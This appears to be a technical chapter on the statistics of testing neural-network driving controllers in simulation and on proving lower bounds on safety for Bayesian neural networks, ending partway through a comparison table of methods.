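The simple bound gives the same margin of error whatever the result. It has to hold even for a controller that fails half the time, whose outcomes vary most, so it is looser than necessary for one that rarely fails. After 738 runs without a failure, it still allows a failure rate of 5%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact probabilities of a series of independent trials. If $s$ of $n$ runs were safe, its lower end is the safety probability at which $s$ or more safe runs would have a chance of only $\gamma/2$. Its upper end is the one at which $s$ or fewer would have that chance. In a formula, the interval is

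$$\Big[B\big(\tfrac\gamma2;\,s,\,n-s+1\big),\ B\big(1-\tfrac\gamma2;\,s+1,\,n-s\big)\Big],$$

where $B(x;a,b)$ is the value below which a Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$ has probability $x$. If every run was safe, the upper end is 1 and the lower end is the solution of $p^n=\gamma/2$. For 738 runs and $\gamma=0.05$, that is 0.995, so the data rule out failure rates above about 0.5%, a tenth of what the simple bound allows.

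| Safe runs out of 738 | Simple bound | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 738 | 0.95 to 1 | 0.995 to 1 |
| 672 (91%) | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.89 to 0.93 |
| 369 (50%) | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.46 to 0.54 |

The Clopper-Pearson interval is also narrower in the worst case. Budde and colleagues calculate that 9,701 runs are enough for a margin of 0.01 at $\gamma=0.05$, about half of the 18,445 that the simple bound requires. They recommend Clopper-Pearson for estimating probabilities and advise against the simple bound, which they call the Okamoto bound. However, the simple bound allows the runs to have different chances of success as long as they are independent, so it also covers a test with a fixed number of runs in each kind of weather.

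Many textbooks teach a third interval, based on the bell curve:

$$\hat\eta_1\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\eta_1(1-\hat\eta_1)}{n}}.$$

If no run fails, the square root is zero and the interval shrinks to the single value 1, as if the controller could never fail, regardless of the number of runs. If one drive in 1,000 fails, a test of 500 runs has a 61% chance of containing no failure, so the nominal 95% interval covers the true value at most 39% of the time. Budde and colleagues also found coverage of about 0.39 for a bell-curve interval in an experiment where the average depended on an outcome with a probability of one in 1,000. Several refinements, such as the Wilson and Agresti-Coull intervals, reach the nominal coverage only on average over all possible probabilities, so they can fall short for the controller under test.

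### Stopping when the interval looks narrow enough

It is unsound to recompute the Clopper-Pearson interval after every run and stop as soon as it is narrow enough, because the resulting intervals can miss the true probability more often than their confidence level allows. Stopping early is appealing because a nearly perfect controller needs fewer runs than a mediocre one.

Suppose a controller's true safety probability is 0.90 and the tester stops as soon as the 95% interval has a half-width of 0.05 or less. If the first 36 runs are all safe, which has a probability of $0.9^{36}$, or 2.3%, the test stops with an interval of 0.903 to 1, which excludes the true value. If there is one failure in the first 36 runs and none in the next 18, which has a probability of 1.4%, the test stops at run 54 with an interval that again lies just above 0.90. The probability of overestimating the controller's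 safety is therefore at least 3.6%, whereas a Clopper-Pearson interval computed once, after a planned number of runs, has at most a 2.5% chance of lying above the true value.

The interval's width depends on the estimate, which makes it a flawed criterion for ending the test. If the first simulated drives happen to include unusually few failures, the estimate is high and the interval is narrow, so the test ends before later failures can correct the estimate. The test continues after unusually many early failures because the interval is then wide.

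Stopping when the result is good is even worse. After 59 safe runs in a row, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that $\eta_1$ is at least 0.95, because a controller below that level has less than a 5% chance of such a series. But if the tester restarts the count after every failure and reports only the final series, a controller with a true safety probability of 0.90 is certain to pass eventually, after about 5,000 runs on average.

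Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, prove a general version of this result for the usual intervals that contain the observed average and shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, including Clopper-Pearson. For each of them there is a true probability for which, if $\gamma$ is small enough, a tester who recomputes the interval forever is certain to see it miss at some point. This happens because the largest fluctuations of the observed average shrink slightly more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, so they eventually exceed any boundary of that width. Even a few looks make a miss more likely. With 95% intervals based on the bell curve, two looks, the second after twice as many runs as the first, raise the chance of at least one miss to about 8%, and ten equally spaced looks raise it to about 19%.

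### Massart's bound and tests in two stages

A sound way to save runs starts from a bound that takes the true probability into account. Jegourel, Sun and Dong (2017), in *Sequential Schemes for Frequentist Estimation of Properties in Statistical Model Checking*, use one that Pascal Massart published in 1990. Write $q=1-\eta_1$ for the failure probability and suppose that it is below one half. The required number of runs is then

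$$n>\frac{2}{9\theta^2}\,\ln\frac2\gamma\;(3q+\theta)\big(3(1-q)-\theta\big).$$

For small $\theta$, the last two factors are close to $9q(1-q)$, which is nine times the variance of a single run's outcome. The variance is 0.25 when half the runs fail but only 0.0475 when one in 20 does. With $q=0.05$, $\theta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.05$, the formula gives 3,725 runs instead of 18,445. (Jegourel and colleagues give 3,283, which matches their formula only with the signs of the two $\theta$s inside the brackets reversed.)

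The formula depends on $q$, which is unknown. Pilot runs can provide a rough interval for $q$ that has a miss probability of at most $\alpha$, a part of the total allowed miss probability $\gamma$. The formula is then applied with $\gamma-\alpha$ in place of $\gamma$ and, in place of $q$, the value in the interval that requires the most runs. For example, if 50 of 1,000 pilot runs fail and $\alpha=0.01$, the 99% Clopper-Pearson interval for the failure probability has an upper limit of about 7.1%, and the formula gives about 5,400 new runs. The total is about 6,400 runs, roughly a third of what the simple bound requires.

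*On the Sequential Massart Algorithm for Statistical Model Checking* (Jegourel, Sun and Dong, 2018) describes a version without a separate pilot. The program updates the rough interval after every run, recomputes the required number of runs, and stops once it has done that many. The simple bound caps the number of runs, at 18,445 in this example. The default $\alpha$ was half of $\gamma$, but the paper reports that a value closer to zero saves considerably more runs.

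Budde and colleagues class the approach as a sound method with two or more steps. This is clearly right when a pilot is followed by a planned number of new runs. The version that checks the results after every run is harder to justify, because its rough interval is guaranteed only for a number of runs fixed in advance, and the proof also treats the final number as fixed. The cautious choice is to use separate stages or a rough interval that stays valid at every check.

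Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, applied the scheme to BNNs to estimate the probability that a sampled network would change its prediction somewhere in a given region around an image. For each sampled network, a verification program searched the whole region for such a change. Each sample therefore took a lot of computation, as it does in a detailed driving simulator.

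### Confidence sequences

An ordinary confidence interval $I_n$ comes with a separate promise for each number of runs:

$$\text{for every } n:\quad P(\eta_1\in I_n)\ge1-\gamma.$$

A confidence sequence $C_1,C_2,\dots$ makes a single promise about all of them together:

$$P(\eta_1\in C_n\ \text{for every } n)\ge1-\gamma.$$

A confidence sequence lets the tester check the results after every run and stop at any point for any reason, including that the results look good. The idea dates from 1967, and Kueffner and colleagues compare several modern versions.

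In the simplest version, the tester plans a series of looks at the results and divides $\gamma$ among them. Look number $i$ can receive $6/(\pi^2i^2)$ of $\gamma$, because these shares never add up to more than one, however many looks there are. Suppose the tester looks after 100, 200, 400 and 800 runs and never sees a failure. With $\gamma=0.05$, the Clopper-Pearson interval at the fourth look has an upper limit of 0.87% on the failure rate. If the tester had planned only one look, after run 800, the limit would have been 0.46%.

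Another version tests every possible safety probability at once. For each candidate value $p$, the program keeps a score that starts at 1. After $m$ runs, of which $s$ were safe, it predicts that the next run will be safe with probability

$$\frac{s+1}{m+2}.$$

After the run, the program divides the probability it had predicted for the actual outcome by the probability that $p$ gives to this outcome, and multiplies the score by the result. If $p$ is the true value, the expected score stays at 1, so by Ville's inequality the chance that the score ever reaches $1/\gamma$ is at most $\gamma$. The program therefore discards each candidate whose score reaches $1/\gamma$ (20 for $\gamma=0.05$), and the remaining candidates form the interval.

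If all $n$ runs have been safe, the score of $p$ is

$$\frac{1}{(n+1)\,p^n}.$$

After 738 safe runs, it is at least 20 for every $p$ up to 0.987, so the data rule out failure rates above 1.3%. Clopper-Pearson gives an upper limit of 0.5% for a single planned analysis. Being able to stop at any time therefore makes the limit about two and a half times as high, though it is still much lower than the simple bound of 5%.

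Kueffner and colleagues developed their methods for Markov decision processes, models in which an agent chooses among actions and each action leads to the next state with some probability. Their program estimates these probabilities from samples and computes the best achievable chance of reaching a goal. It needed 50 times fewer samples on average than an earlier sound method. That saving doesn't carry over to a driving test in which the controller is fixed and the tester only counts safe runs. Part of the saving came from choosing which actions to sample, and a tester can't choose the actions of a fixed controller.

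Some questions need only a yes or no answer, such as whether a controller is 0.95-safe. For these, Budde and colleagues recommend Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which compares two possible probabilities of a safe run, such as 0.95 and 0.90. A safe run adds $\ln(0.95/0.90)=0.054$ to a total, and a failure subtracts $\ln(0.10/0.05)=0.693$. With a 5% chance of error in each direction, the test accepts the controller when the total reaches $\ln19=2.94$ and rejects it at $-2.94$. It can accept after 55 safe runs in a row or reject after five failures in a row. If the true probability lies between 0.90 and 0.95, the test may give either answer.

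### Errors in existing tools

Stopping rules matter in practice because engineers usually leave the statistics to a program. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of the statistical model checkers they knew of. When the user fixes the number of runs, five of eight tools had a sound method for probabilities, though three of those five used the simple bound, which gives wider intervals than necessary. When the user fixes the margin and the tool chooses the number of runs, only two of ten had a sound method, and both used the simple bound.

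A tool can be reliable when the user fixes the number of runs but not when the user fixes the margin. UPPAAL SMC and COSMOS computed Clopper-Pearson intervals for a fixed number of runs. For a given margin, UPPAAL SMC recomputed the Clopper-Pearson interval until it was narrow enough, which is the unsound procedure described above, and COSMOS did the same with a bell-curve interval. PRISM, a widely used model checker, used by default an interval based on Student's t-distribution in both modes, which doesn't guarantee coverage for probabilities either.

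Unsound methods can still be useful, because their coverage is often close to the nominal level. The shortfall is largest for small samples and for probabilities near 0 or 1, and safety tests usually concern probabilities near 1. Budde and colleagues added their recommended methods to their tool, MODES, which calculates in advance how many runs Clopper-Pearson needs in the worst case. This gives up some of the savings from looking at the data, but the result is sound.

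Similar errors appear in research on Markov decision processes. According to Kueffner and colleagues, most published methods that alternate between sampling and computing intervals reuse the full miss probability in every round, which invalidates their correctness proofs. The one exception they found divided it correctly in the paper, but a bug kept its original code from doing so. *Adaptive Stopping Algorithms Based on Concentration Inequalities* states that methods of this kind can use smaller samples with the same guarantee only if the stopping rule is proved to have the right properties.

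### Several claims from one miss probability

Studies usually estimate several safety probabilities; three controllers tested in four kinds of weather, for example, give twelve. If each has its own test with $\gamma=0.05$, the chance that at least one interval misses the true probability could be as high as 46% if the tests are independent, and up to 60% otherwise. A summary that reports only the highest of the twelve estimates is especially likely to give an overestimate.

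As with decision confidence over many frames, dividing $\gamma$ by 12 makes all twelve claims hold together with 95% probability. The number of runs for each claim becomes

$$\frac{1}{2\times0.05^2}\ln\frac{2\times12}{0.05}\approx1{,}235,$$

compared with 738 for a single claim. This is an increase of two thirds, because the number of claims enters only through the logarithm. A hundred joint claims would take 1,659 runs each. If every claim concerns a different controller or different weather, each needs its own set of runs, so the twelve would take 14,820 altogether.

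A tester who makes several claims and checks the results repeatedly has to divide the miss probability $\gamma$ among both the claims and the checks. *MMCTest* (2012) provides a rule for many simultaneous tests. By run $k$, it has allocated a share $k/(k+r)$ of $\gamma$, where $r$ is a constant, and it divides each newly allocated amount equally among the claims. With $r=1{,}000$, it has allocated half of $\gamma$ by run 1,000, and some always remains for later checks.

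Some groups of claims can be tested together without extra runs. For quantities that take more than two values, Budde and colleagues recommend the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. By this inequality, the probability that the observed distribution of a quantity differs from the true one by more than $\theta$ anywhere is at most $2e^{-2n\theta^2}$, the same expression as in the simple bound. If the tester records the step at which each run first becomes unsafe, the 738 runs give the safety probability for every horizon up to $T$ simultaneously, each within 0.05. Recording the smallest distance to the lane boundary does the same for every possible safety margin. For this, the simulator must continue each run to the horizon, because if a run ends at the first boundary crossing, the tester can't tell how far outside the car would have gone.

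### Tuning and testing on the same runs

Runs used to choose a controller or a warning threshold tend to overestimate its safety, because picking the highest estimate favours lucky results. Suppose an engineer tries 20 thresholds, simulates 100 runs with each and keeps the one with the highest estimated safety probability. If all 20 have a true safety probability of 0.90 and the runs are independent, the highest estimate will average about 0.95. New runs with the chosen threshold would average 0.90.

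The effect can be much larger if the engineer sets the threshold after looking at the uncertainty scores in each run. If the threshold is just below the lowest of the peak scores that preceded the recorded crashes, it is guaranteed to catch all of those crashes, so the number caught is very weak evidence that it would catch the next one.

Michelmore and colleagues chose their warning thresholds after watching earlier runs of the obstacle test. To get evidence for a safety probability with such thresholds, the tester has to fix every setting before simulating new runs, and then count all of those runs. If the engineer adjusts a threshold because the result is disappointing, those runs also become tuning data.

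When the candidate thresholds are known in advance, the engineer can treat each one as a claim instead of running a separate test. With 20 thresholds, dividing $\gamma$ by 20 gives 1,337 runs per threshold, or 26,740 in total. All 20 intervals then hold together with 95% probability, so the interval for the best threshold holds too, however the engineer picked it. Tuning with 100 runs per threshold and testing the best one with 738 new runs takes 2,738 in total, so a separate test usually needs fewer runs.

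The same issue arises when a failed test leads to a new version of the controller. Michelmore and colleagues propose collecting more training data where safety estimates are low, and expect that a dropout controller retrained in all weathers would probably get a perfect score at the roundabout. The retrained network would be a new controller, so it would need new runs. If a team keeps retraining and testing until one version passes, the chance of passing by luck grows with the number of attempts. One remedy is to give the first version half of $\gamma$, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, with new runs each time. At a margin of 0.05, the first version then needs 877 runs and the fifth needs 1,431.

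## Proving lower bounds on safety instead of sampling runs

Simulating more runs narrows the interval around the estimated safety probability, but the interval can still miss the true value. A certified lower bound, by contrast, is proved to be no greater than the true safety probability of a stated mathematical model. The proof covers every state and disturbance the model allows, including rare ones that no simulated run happens to reach.

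A proof needs much more information than a simulation, which only requires a program that can run. It needs equations, or at least computable bounds, for how the car moves, how its position and surroundings determine the camera image, and how the network turns that image into a command. The network is already a long formula, but a simulator such as CARLA produces the image with a large graphics program that nobody can analyse as a formula. Most proofs therefore leave out the camera and either deal with a single image or assume that the controller knows the exact state.

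### How many sampled networks withstand a small change

The simplest case is a single decision, where a BNN has classified an image. The question is what share of the networks in its posterior would keep their answer under every small change to that image. Cardelli and colleagues combined proof with sampling. Their exhaustive search proves whether each sampled network keeps its answer, but the share of networks that pass is still an estimate. To get within 0.075 of the true share, with a 0.075 probability of missing, the simple bound requires 292 networks. Massart's scheme needs at most 171 when the probability that the answer changes is clearly below 0.1.

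The exhaustive search was slow, so the team applied it only to a marked part of each image, using a network with 512 hidden neurons to distinguish handwritten ones from sevens. As the allowed change grew, the share of robust networks fell gradually when the team approximated the posterior with HMC or variational inference, but fell sharply from 1 to 0 with dropout. The dropout networks behaved almost like a single network, which suggests that dropout underestimated the uncertainty.

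For larger networks, including one with over four million weights that classified traffic signs, the team used known attack methods instead of an exhaustive search. A failed attack doesn't prove that no other change would succeed, so these results can overestimate robustness.

### Boxes of safe weights

To replace the estimate with a proof, one has to reason about infinitely many networks at once. Call a setting of the weights safe if its network gives an acceptable output for every image in the region. The probability we want is the posterior probability of the set $C$ of all safe weights:

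$$P_{\text{safe}}=\int_C p(w\mid\mathcal D)\,dw.$$

Nobody can compute $C$ exactly for a network of useful size, but any part of it gives a lower bound. A method from 2020 finds such parts as follows:

1. Draw a setting of the weights from the posterior.
2. Put a box around it by letting each weight vary by a fixed number of standard deviations.
3. Carry lower and upper limits for every neuron through the network, so that they hold for all weights in the box and all images in the region.
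4. Keep the box if even the worst output within the final limits is acceptable.
5. After many draws, add up the posterior probability of the boxes, counting overlaps once.

Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has only two weights. For an input of 1, its output is

$$\max\big(0,\;w_2\max(0,w_1)\big),$$

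and an output of at most 1 is safe. Suppose both weights follow a standard Gaussian. If $w_1$ is negative, the output is zero whatever $w_2$ is, so half of the posterior is safe. Another quarter is safe because $w_1$ is positive and $w_2$ negative. If both weights lie between 0 and 1, their product is at most 1, which adds $0.341^2\approx0.117$. These three boxes prove a lower bound of 0.867, while the true probability is about 0.948. The missing part lies along the curve $w_1w_2=1$, where large boxes don't fit.

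Boxes become much less efficient as the number of weights grows. A box that extends three standard deviations on each side contains 99.7% of the distribution of one weight, but only about 7% of the joint distribution of 1,000 independent weights. For PilotNet's 250,000 weights, a single box would have to extend about five standard deviations on each side to contain 90% of the posterior. Every network inside the box would have to be safe, even one with all its weights at their worst values at once.

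Batten and colleagues therefore enlarge each box until the check fails, instead of fixing its size in advance. A second version uses the network's gradient to extend the box further in the directions that should make the output safer. The table gives the average certified probability, in percent, for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). All three methods had the same number of calls to the checking program.

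| Network | Allowed change to the image | Fixed boxes | Growing boxes | Growing boxes with gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one layer of 128 | 0.025 | 26.0 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| MNIST, one layer of 512 | 0.025 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
| MNIST, two layers of 50 | 0.01 | 58.6 | 67.3 | 71.8 |
| MNIST, two layers of 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, last three layers Bayesian | 0 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 35.6 |

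The network with one layer of 512 neurons has about 407,000 weights, more than PilotNet, but the standard deviation of its weights was only about 0.00001, so even a box of five standard deviations contains nearly identical networks. The network with two layers of 50 neurons had a posterior about 100 times as wide. Only the last layers of the CIFAR-10 network are Bayesian, as in the Oxford driving controllers. This network classified 72% of test images correctly, but its bound is only 35.6%, even for unchanged images.

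The team also found an error in the published code for the 2020 method. For each weight, the code added the probabilities of its intervals across all the safe boxes, then multiplied the totals. Suppose there are two weights, and the safe boxes are the quadrants where both are negative or both are positive, which together contain half of the posterior. Each weight's negative and positive intervals have a total probability of 1, so the faulty calculation gives $1\times1=1$. The method itself is correct, and the results in the table come from corrected code.

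### Working backwards from the goal

A safe drive requires many decisions in a row, each made in a state that depends on the earlier ones. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks*, extended the box method to such trajectories. Here the BNN predicts how the vehicle moves, and a separate, fixed policy controls it. If $f^w$ is the network with weights $w$ and $v_k$ is Gaussian noise, the model is

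$$x_{k+1}=f^w(x_k,u_k)+v_k,\qquad u_k=\pi_k(x_k).$$

The policy receives the exact state $x_k$, so there is no camera in the model. The task is to reach a goal region $G$ within $N$ steps and to stay in a safe set $S$ until then. Let $V_k(x)$ be the probability of success from state $x$ at step $k$. At the last step it is 1 inside the goal and 0 elsewhere. For earlier steps, it is 1 inside the goal, 0 in unsafe states, and otherwise the average of the next step's values:

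$$V_k(x)=\int V_{k+1}(x')\,p\big(x'\mid x,\pi_k(x),\mathcal D\big)\,dx'.$$

The finite-horizon safety probability follows from the same recursion if one starts with the value 1 in every safe state and drops the goal.

The integral has no exact formula for a BNN, so the program divides the states into small cells and computes a lower bound $K_k(q)$ for each cell $q$. It begins with 1 for the cells in the goal and 0 for the rest. Then, for each earlier step and each cell, it does the following:

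1. Choose a target value $v$, such as the highest bound that any nearby cell has at the next step.
2. Draw weights from the posterior and put a box around them.
3. Compute limits on the next state that hold for every state in the cell, every setting of the weights in the box and all but the most extreme noise.
4. Accept the box if every cell within these limits has a bound of at least $v$ at the next step.
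5. Multiply $v$ by the posterior probability of the accepted boxes and by an allowance for extreme noise.

Take a cell A next to the goal and a cell B one step further away, and ignore the noise. If weights with a posterior probability of 0.9 take every state in A to the goal, the bound for A is 0.9. If weights with a probability of 0.95 take every state in B into A, the bound for B is

$$0.95\times0.9=0.855.$$

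The calculation treats the remaining 5% of weights as failures, although some of them may take the vehicle from B to the goal by another route. It also treats a box as a failure if even one state in the cell might fail. These losses accumulate from step to step, so the true probability can be much higher than the bound.

The allowance for noise also accumulates with each step. Both papers on this method use limits that contain the noise in each state variable 99% of the time. With four state variables, each step multiplies the bound by $0.99^4\approx0.96$, so a state ten steps from the goal can't have a bound above 0.67. Wider limits would increase this factor but also widen the range of possible next states, so fewer boxes would pass.

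### Bounds, dimensions and computing time

Wicker and colleagues compared their 2021 bounds with the success rate in 100 simulated trajectories for starting states close to the goal. They tested the original policy and a second policy they trained to raise the bound.

| Vehicle | Original: simulated | Original: proved | Improved: simulated | Improved: proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding puck | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
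| Car on a plane, zigzag course | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Hovercraft | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The improved puck also did better in simulation, so the training changed its behaviour, not just how easy it was to verify. A bound of zero doesn't mean that a state is dangerous. In another test, some states directly behind an obstacle had a bound of zero, even though sampled trajectories from those states went around the obstacle and reached the goal.

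The puck, the car and the hovercraft have three to five state variables, and the BNNs that predict their motion have one hidden layer of 64 neurons. The paper also describes certification for a robot car with 25 dimensions, but that proof covers a single step and shows only that the action doesn't move the car away from the goal. A full trajectory would have required too many cells. With ten divisions per variable, four variables give 10,000 cells and eight give 100 million. A grid over the pixels of the Oxford controllers' images would need $10^{3{,}072}$ cells even at this coarse resolution.

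The extended version, *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023), gives the computing times. The vehicle was a point mass with two position and two velocity variables, and the BNN had 50 hidden neurons. Training the original policy and the BNN took about 10 minutes, but certifying a horizon of 50 steps took 6 hours on 90 processor cores. Finding a policy with better bounds took 8 hours. The program tried 100 actions in every cell and kept the one with the highest bound.

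| Obstacle layout and policy | Successful simulated runs | Average bound over all states | States with a bound above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| One obstacle, original | 79% | 0.21 | 64% |
| One obstacle, improved | 94% | 0.79 | 81% |
| Three obstacles, original | 81% | 0.19 | 48% |
| Three obstacles, improved | 94% | 0.60 | 62% |
| Zigzag, original | 82% | 0.19 | 19% |
| Zigzag, improved | 100% | 0.71 | 91% |

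The simulated runs started from one place, while the bounds are averages over the whole map, so the gap between the two doesn't directly measure how loose the bounds are. With one obstacle and the improved policy, the states with a bound above zero have an average bound of $0.789/0.808\approx0.98$, but under the published formula no state outside the goal can exceed 0.96. Either a large share of these states lie in the goal, or the reported numbers leave out the allowance for noise.

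Deeper networks are harder to verify because the limits on the neurons' values widen from layer to layer. With 12 neurons per layer, the average lower bound was 0.81 for one hidden layer, 0.76 for two and 0.62 for three. Drawing more boxes took 1.5 times as long but raised the three-layer bound to 0.87, so much of the loss came from drawing too few boxes.

The bounds also depend on how the posterior was approximated. For the original policy with one obstacle, the average bound was 0.40 with variational inference and 0.21 with HMC. Wicker and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that variational inference tends to underestimate uncertainty. In this test, its epistemic uncertainty was 5 to 10 times lower than with HMC. An overconfident model is therefore easier to certify. The proof is correct for either BNN, but the one with the higher bound may describe the real vehicle less accurately.

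### One unknown vehicle, or a new one at every step

The recursion averages over the posterior at every step. This amounts to drawing new weights for each step, as if the vehicle's mass or tyre grip could change ten times a second. Wicker and colleagues state this assumption and note that it is common in the literature. A real vehicle's dynamics are usually fixed for the whole drive, though we don't know exactly what they are. Drawing weights once per drive instead of once per step can give a very different probability.

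Suppose a car has a steering bias that moves it 30 cm sideways per step, and it leaves its lane once it is more than 70 cm from the centre. The posterior gives equal probability to a bias to the left and a bias to the right. A real car with a fixed bias is 90 cm from the centre after three steps, so its safety probability is zero. If the model redraws the direction at each step, the car leaves the lane only if all three draws agree, which has probability 1/4, so the model gives a safety probability of 0.75. A proved lower bound of 0.7 would be valid for this model but wrong for the car.

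The error can also go the other way. If 10% of the posterior describes a vehicle that crashes at the first step and 90% describes one that never crashes, a vehicle drawn once and kept fixed survives ten steps with probability 0.9. With a new draw at every step, the probability is $0.9^{10}\approx0.35$. Redrawing lets errors in opposite directions cancel, but it also risks a draw from the bad part of the posterior at every step. A bound proved under one assumption therefore can't replace a bound proved under the other.

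### A Bayesian controller that stays safe indefinitely

In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues use a Bayesian controller and assume the vehicle's motion is known exactly and has no noise. They want every run to be safe for an unlimited time, because they consider a high probability of safety insufficient for a fleet of millions of cars.

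An ordinary BNN can't satisfy this requirement. Imagine a vehicle at a distance $x$ from the lane centre, with a controller that has a single weight $w$:

$$x_{t+1}=1.2\,x_t-w\,x_t=(1.2-w)\,x_t.$$

Suppose $w$ has mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.15. For any $w$ within two standard deviations of the mean, between 0.4 and 1.0, each step multiplies the distance by a number between 0.2 and 0.8, so the vehicle returns to the centre. If $w$ is below 0.2, the distance grows at every step. A Gaussian gives such values a probability of about 0.04%, so some runs will eventually fail if the controller keeps drawing new weights.

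Lechner and colleagues therefore look for a safe weight set, in which each weight lies within a certain distance of its mean, and let the controller reject all other weights. To prove that the set is safe, they use a positive invariant, a set of states with three properties:

- It contains every possible starting state.
- It contains no unsafe state.
- From any state in it, every network in the safe weight set leads to another state in it.

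In the example, the states within 1 metre of the centre form such a set if the vehicle starts there and anything further away is unsafe. No step can take the vehicle out of the set, so it stays there for any number of steps. This is true whether the controller keeps one network for the whole drive or draws a new one at each step, because the third property holds for all of these networks.

For more complicated systems, a second neural network learns the invariant. It takes in a state and outputs a number that should be positive or zero for states in the set and negative for all others. The search is a loop:

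1. Train this network on starting states, unsafe states and, optionally, other states labelled by simulating what happens from them.
2. Let a constraint solver search for any violation of the three properties.
3. If it finds one, add it to the training data and train again.
4. If the solver proves that there is none, the set is a valid invariant. Enlarge the safe weight set and repeat.

A wrong guess during training does no harm because only the solver's result counts. The solver has to check every network in the safe weight set, which would normally mean multiplying unknown weights by unknown neuron values. Lechner and colleagues avoid this by using neurons whose output is never negative. For any neuron value, the largest weight then gives the largest product and the smallest weight gives the smallest, so the limits are linear and standard optimization software can handle them.

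The three test tasks were stabilizing an unstable linear system, keeping an inverted pendulum upright, and avoiding an approaching intruder. Each has only two or three state variables. The table shows the largest range of weights, in standard deviations around the mean, for which the proof succeeded when the training data included simulated states.

| Task | Random layers | Proved range | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
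| Linear system | From the second layer on | ±2 | 760 s |
| Linear system | All | ±0.5 | 96 s |
| Pendulum | From the second layer on | ±2 | 40 s |
| Pendulum | All | ±1.5 | 877 s |
| Collision avoidance | From the second layer on | ±2 | 154 s |
| Collision avoidance | All | ±1.5 | 225 s |

Without retraining on violations, the search succeeded in only one of the six cases. A failed search doesn't show that the weights are unsafe, because the method can't prove that.

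Rejecting out-of-range weights can change the controller substantially, even when each range is wide. About 95% of each weight's distribution lies within two standard deviations of its mean, but with 100 independent weights, only about 1% of networks have every weight in that range. The proof applies to a controller restricted to these networks, so it gives almost no information about the original one. The restricted controller can still sample networks quickly by redrawing each weight separately until it is in range. However, the restriction also removes much of the disagreement among sampled networks, which the uncertainty scores use as a warning sign.

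### Barrier functions for random motion

When the motion is random, a set that the vehicle can never leave may not exist. A barrier function $B$ can still limit the probability of leaving the safe set. It gives each state a number that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If its expected value rises by at most $c$ per step from any safe state, then

$$P(\text{unsafe within } T \text{ steps})\le B(x_0)+cT.$$

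This follows from Ville's inequality, which also underlies confidence sequences. For example, if $B(x_0)=0.01$ and $c=0.0001$, the probability of staying safe for 600 steps is at least 0.93. The proof requires checking one condition per state instead of working backwards through 600 steps, but finding a suitable $B$ can be difficult.

A posterior over the vehicle's motion can enter this calculation in two ways. If the expected value averages over the posterior at each step, the result has the same weakness as the backward recursion, because it describes a vehicle whose behaviour changes at every step. For a fixed but unknown vehicle, one can instead require the condition to hold separately for every $w$ in a set of weights. If this set has a posterior probability of 0.95, the safety probability is at least

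$$0.95\times0.93\approx0.88.$$

In the steering bias example, no barrier function could satisfy the condition for either direction with a useful bound, which is the correct answer. The result still relies on the posterior assigning the right probability to the set, and that probability depends on the prior and the approximation.

### Bounds that don't need the right prior

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2021), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, avoid this reliance on the prior. Their method needs no equations for the vehicle, but it does need a sample of $N$ independent training environments, such as rooms with different obstacles, from the same distribution as the future ones. Before looking at them, one chooses a prior distribution $P_0$ over policies. Training then produces another distribution $P$. Let the cost of a drive lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\gamma$ over the choice of training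 environments, the expected cost in a new environment is at most

$$\text{average training cost}+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\gamma)}{2N}}.$$

If the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, this is a bound on the collision probability. With 1,000 environments, $\gamma=0.01$ and a KL divergence of 10, the square root is about 0.097, so a collision rate of 5% in training gives a bound of 14.7%. A separate test on 1,000 new environments would need a margin of only about 0.048. But PAC-Bayes lets one train and certify on the same environments, and the KL term accounts for how far training has moved the policies from the prior.

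A poor prior weakens the bound but never invalidates it. $P$ doesn't have to be a Bayesian posterior. For large networks, the KL term can make the bound too loose. If each of PilotNet's weights contributed just 0.01 to the KL divergence, the total would be 2,500 and the bound would exceed 1. The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from $P$ for each drive, but the Oxford controllers combined many sampled networks into one command. A bound on the average cost of the separate networks doesn't cover that combination.

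This guarantee is statistical, like those from simulated runs, and it can fail if the training environments happen to be unrepresentative. It applies to new environments only if they come from the same distribution as the training environments.

### Controllers that steer from images

Proving anything about the motion of a vehicle with a camera requires a model of the camera's images. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a learned image generator, a neural network that produces a camera image for a given state. The generator and the controller form one network from state to command, and a verification program can compute limits on that network's output. The method combines these limits with statistical bounds, so the final guarantee is partly a proof and partly an estimate.

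The generator replaces the graphics program that nobody could analyse, but the proof then covers only images the generator can produce. If it has never learned to produce glare or worn lane markings, the proof doesn't cover failures they cause. Testing the generator against real images can reveal such gaps, but it can't prove that none remain.

### What each method proves

The methods differ in what they prove and in the model the proof covers. The trajectory proofs by Wicker and colleagues and by Lechner and colleagues assume that the policy receives the state directly, so they don't apply to the Oxford controllers without changes. Semi-probabilistic verification allows camera input, but only if a learned generator produces the images.

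| Method | Result | Model it applies to | Size in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardelli and colleagues | Estimated share of networks that withstand every small change | One image and a posterior over classifiers | 512 hidden neurons for the exhaustive check, on part of an image |
| Batten and colleagues | Lower bound on that share | One image and a posterior over classifiers | About 407,000 weights with a very narrow posterior |
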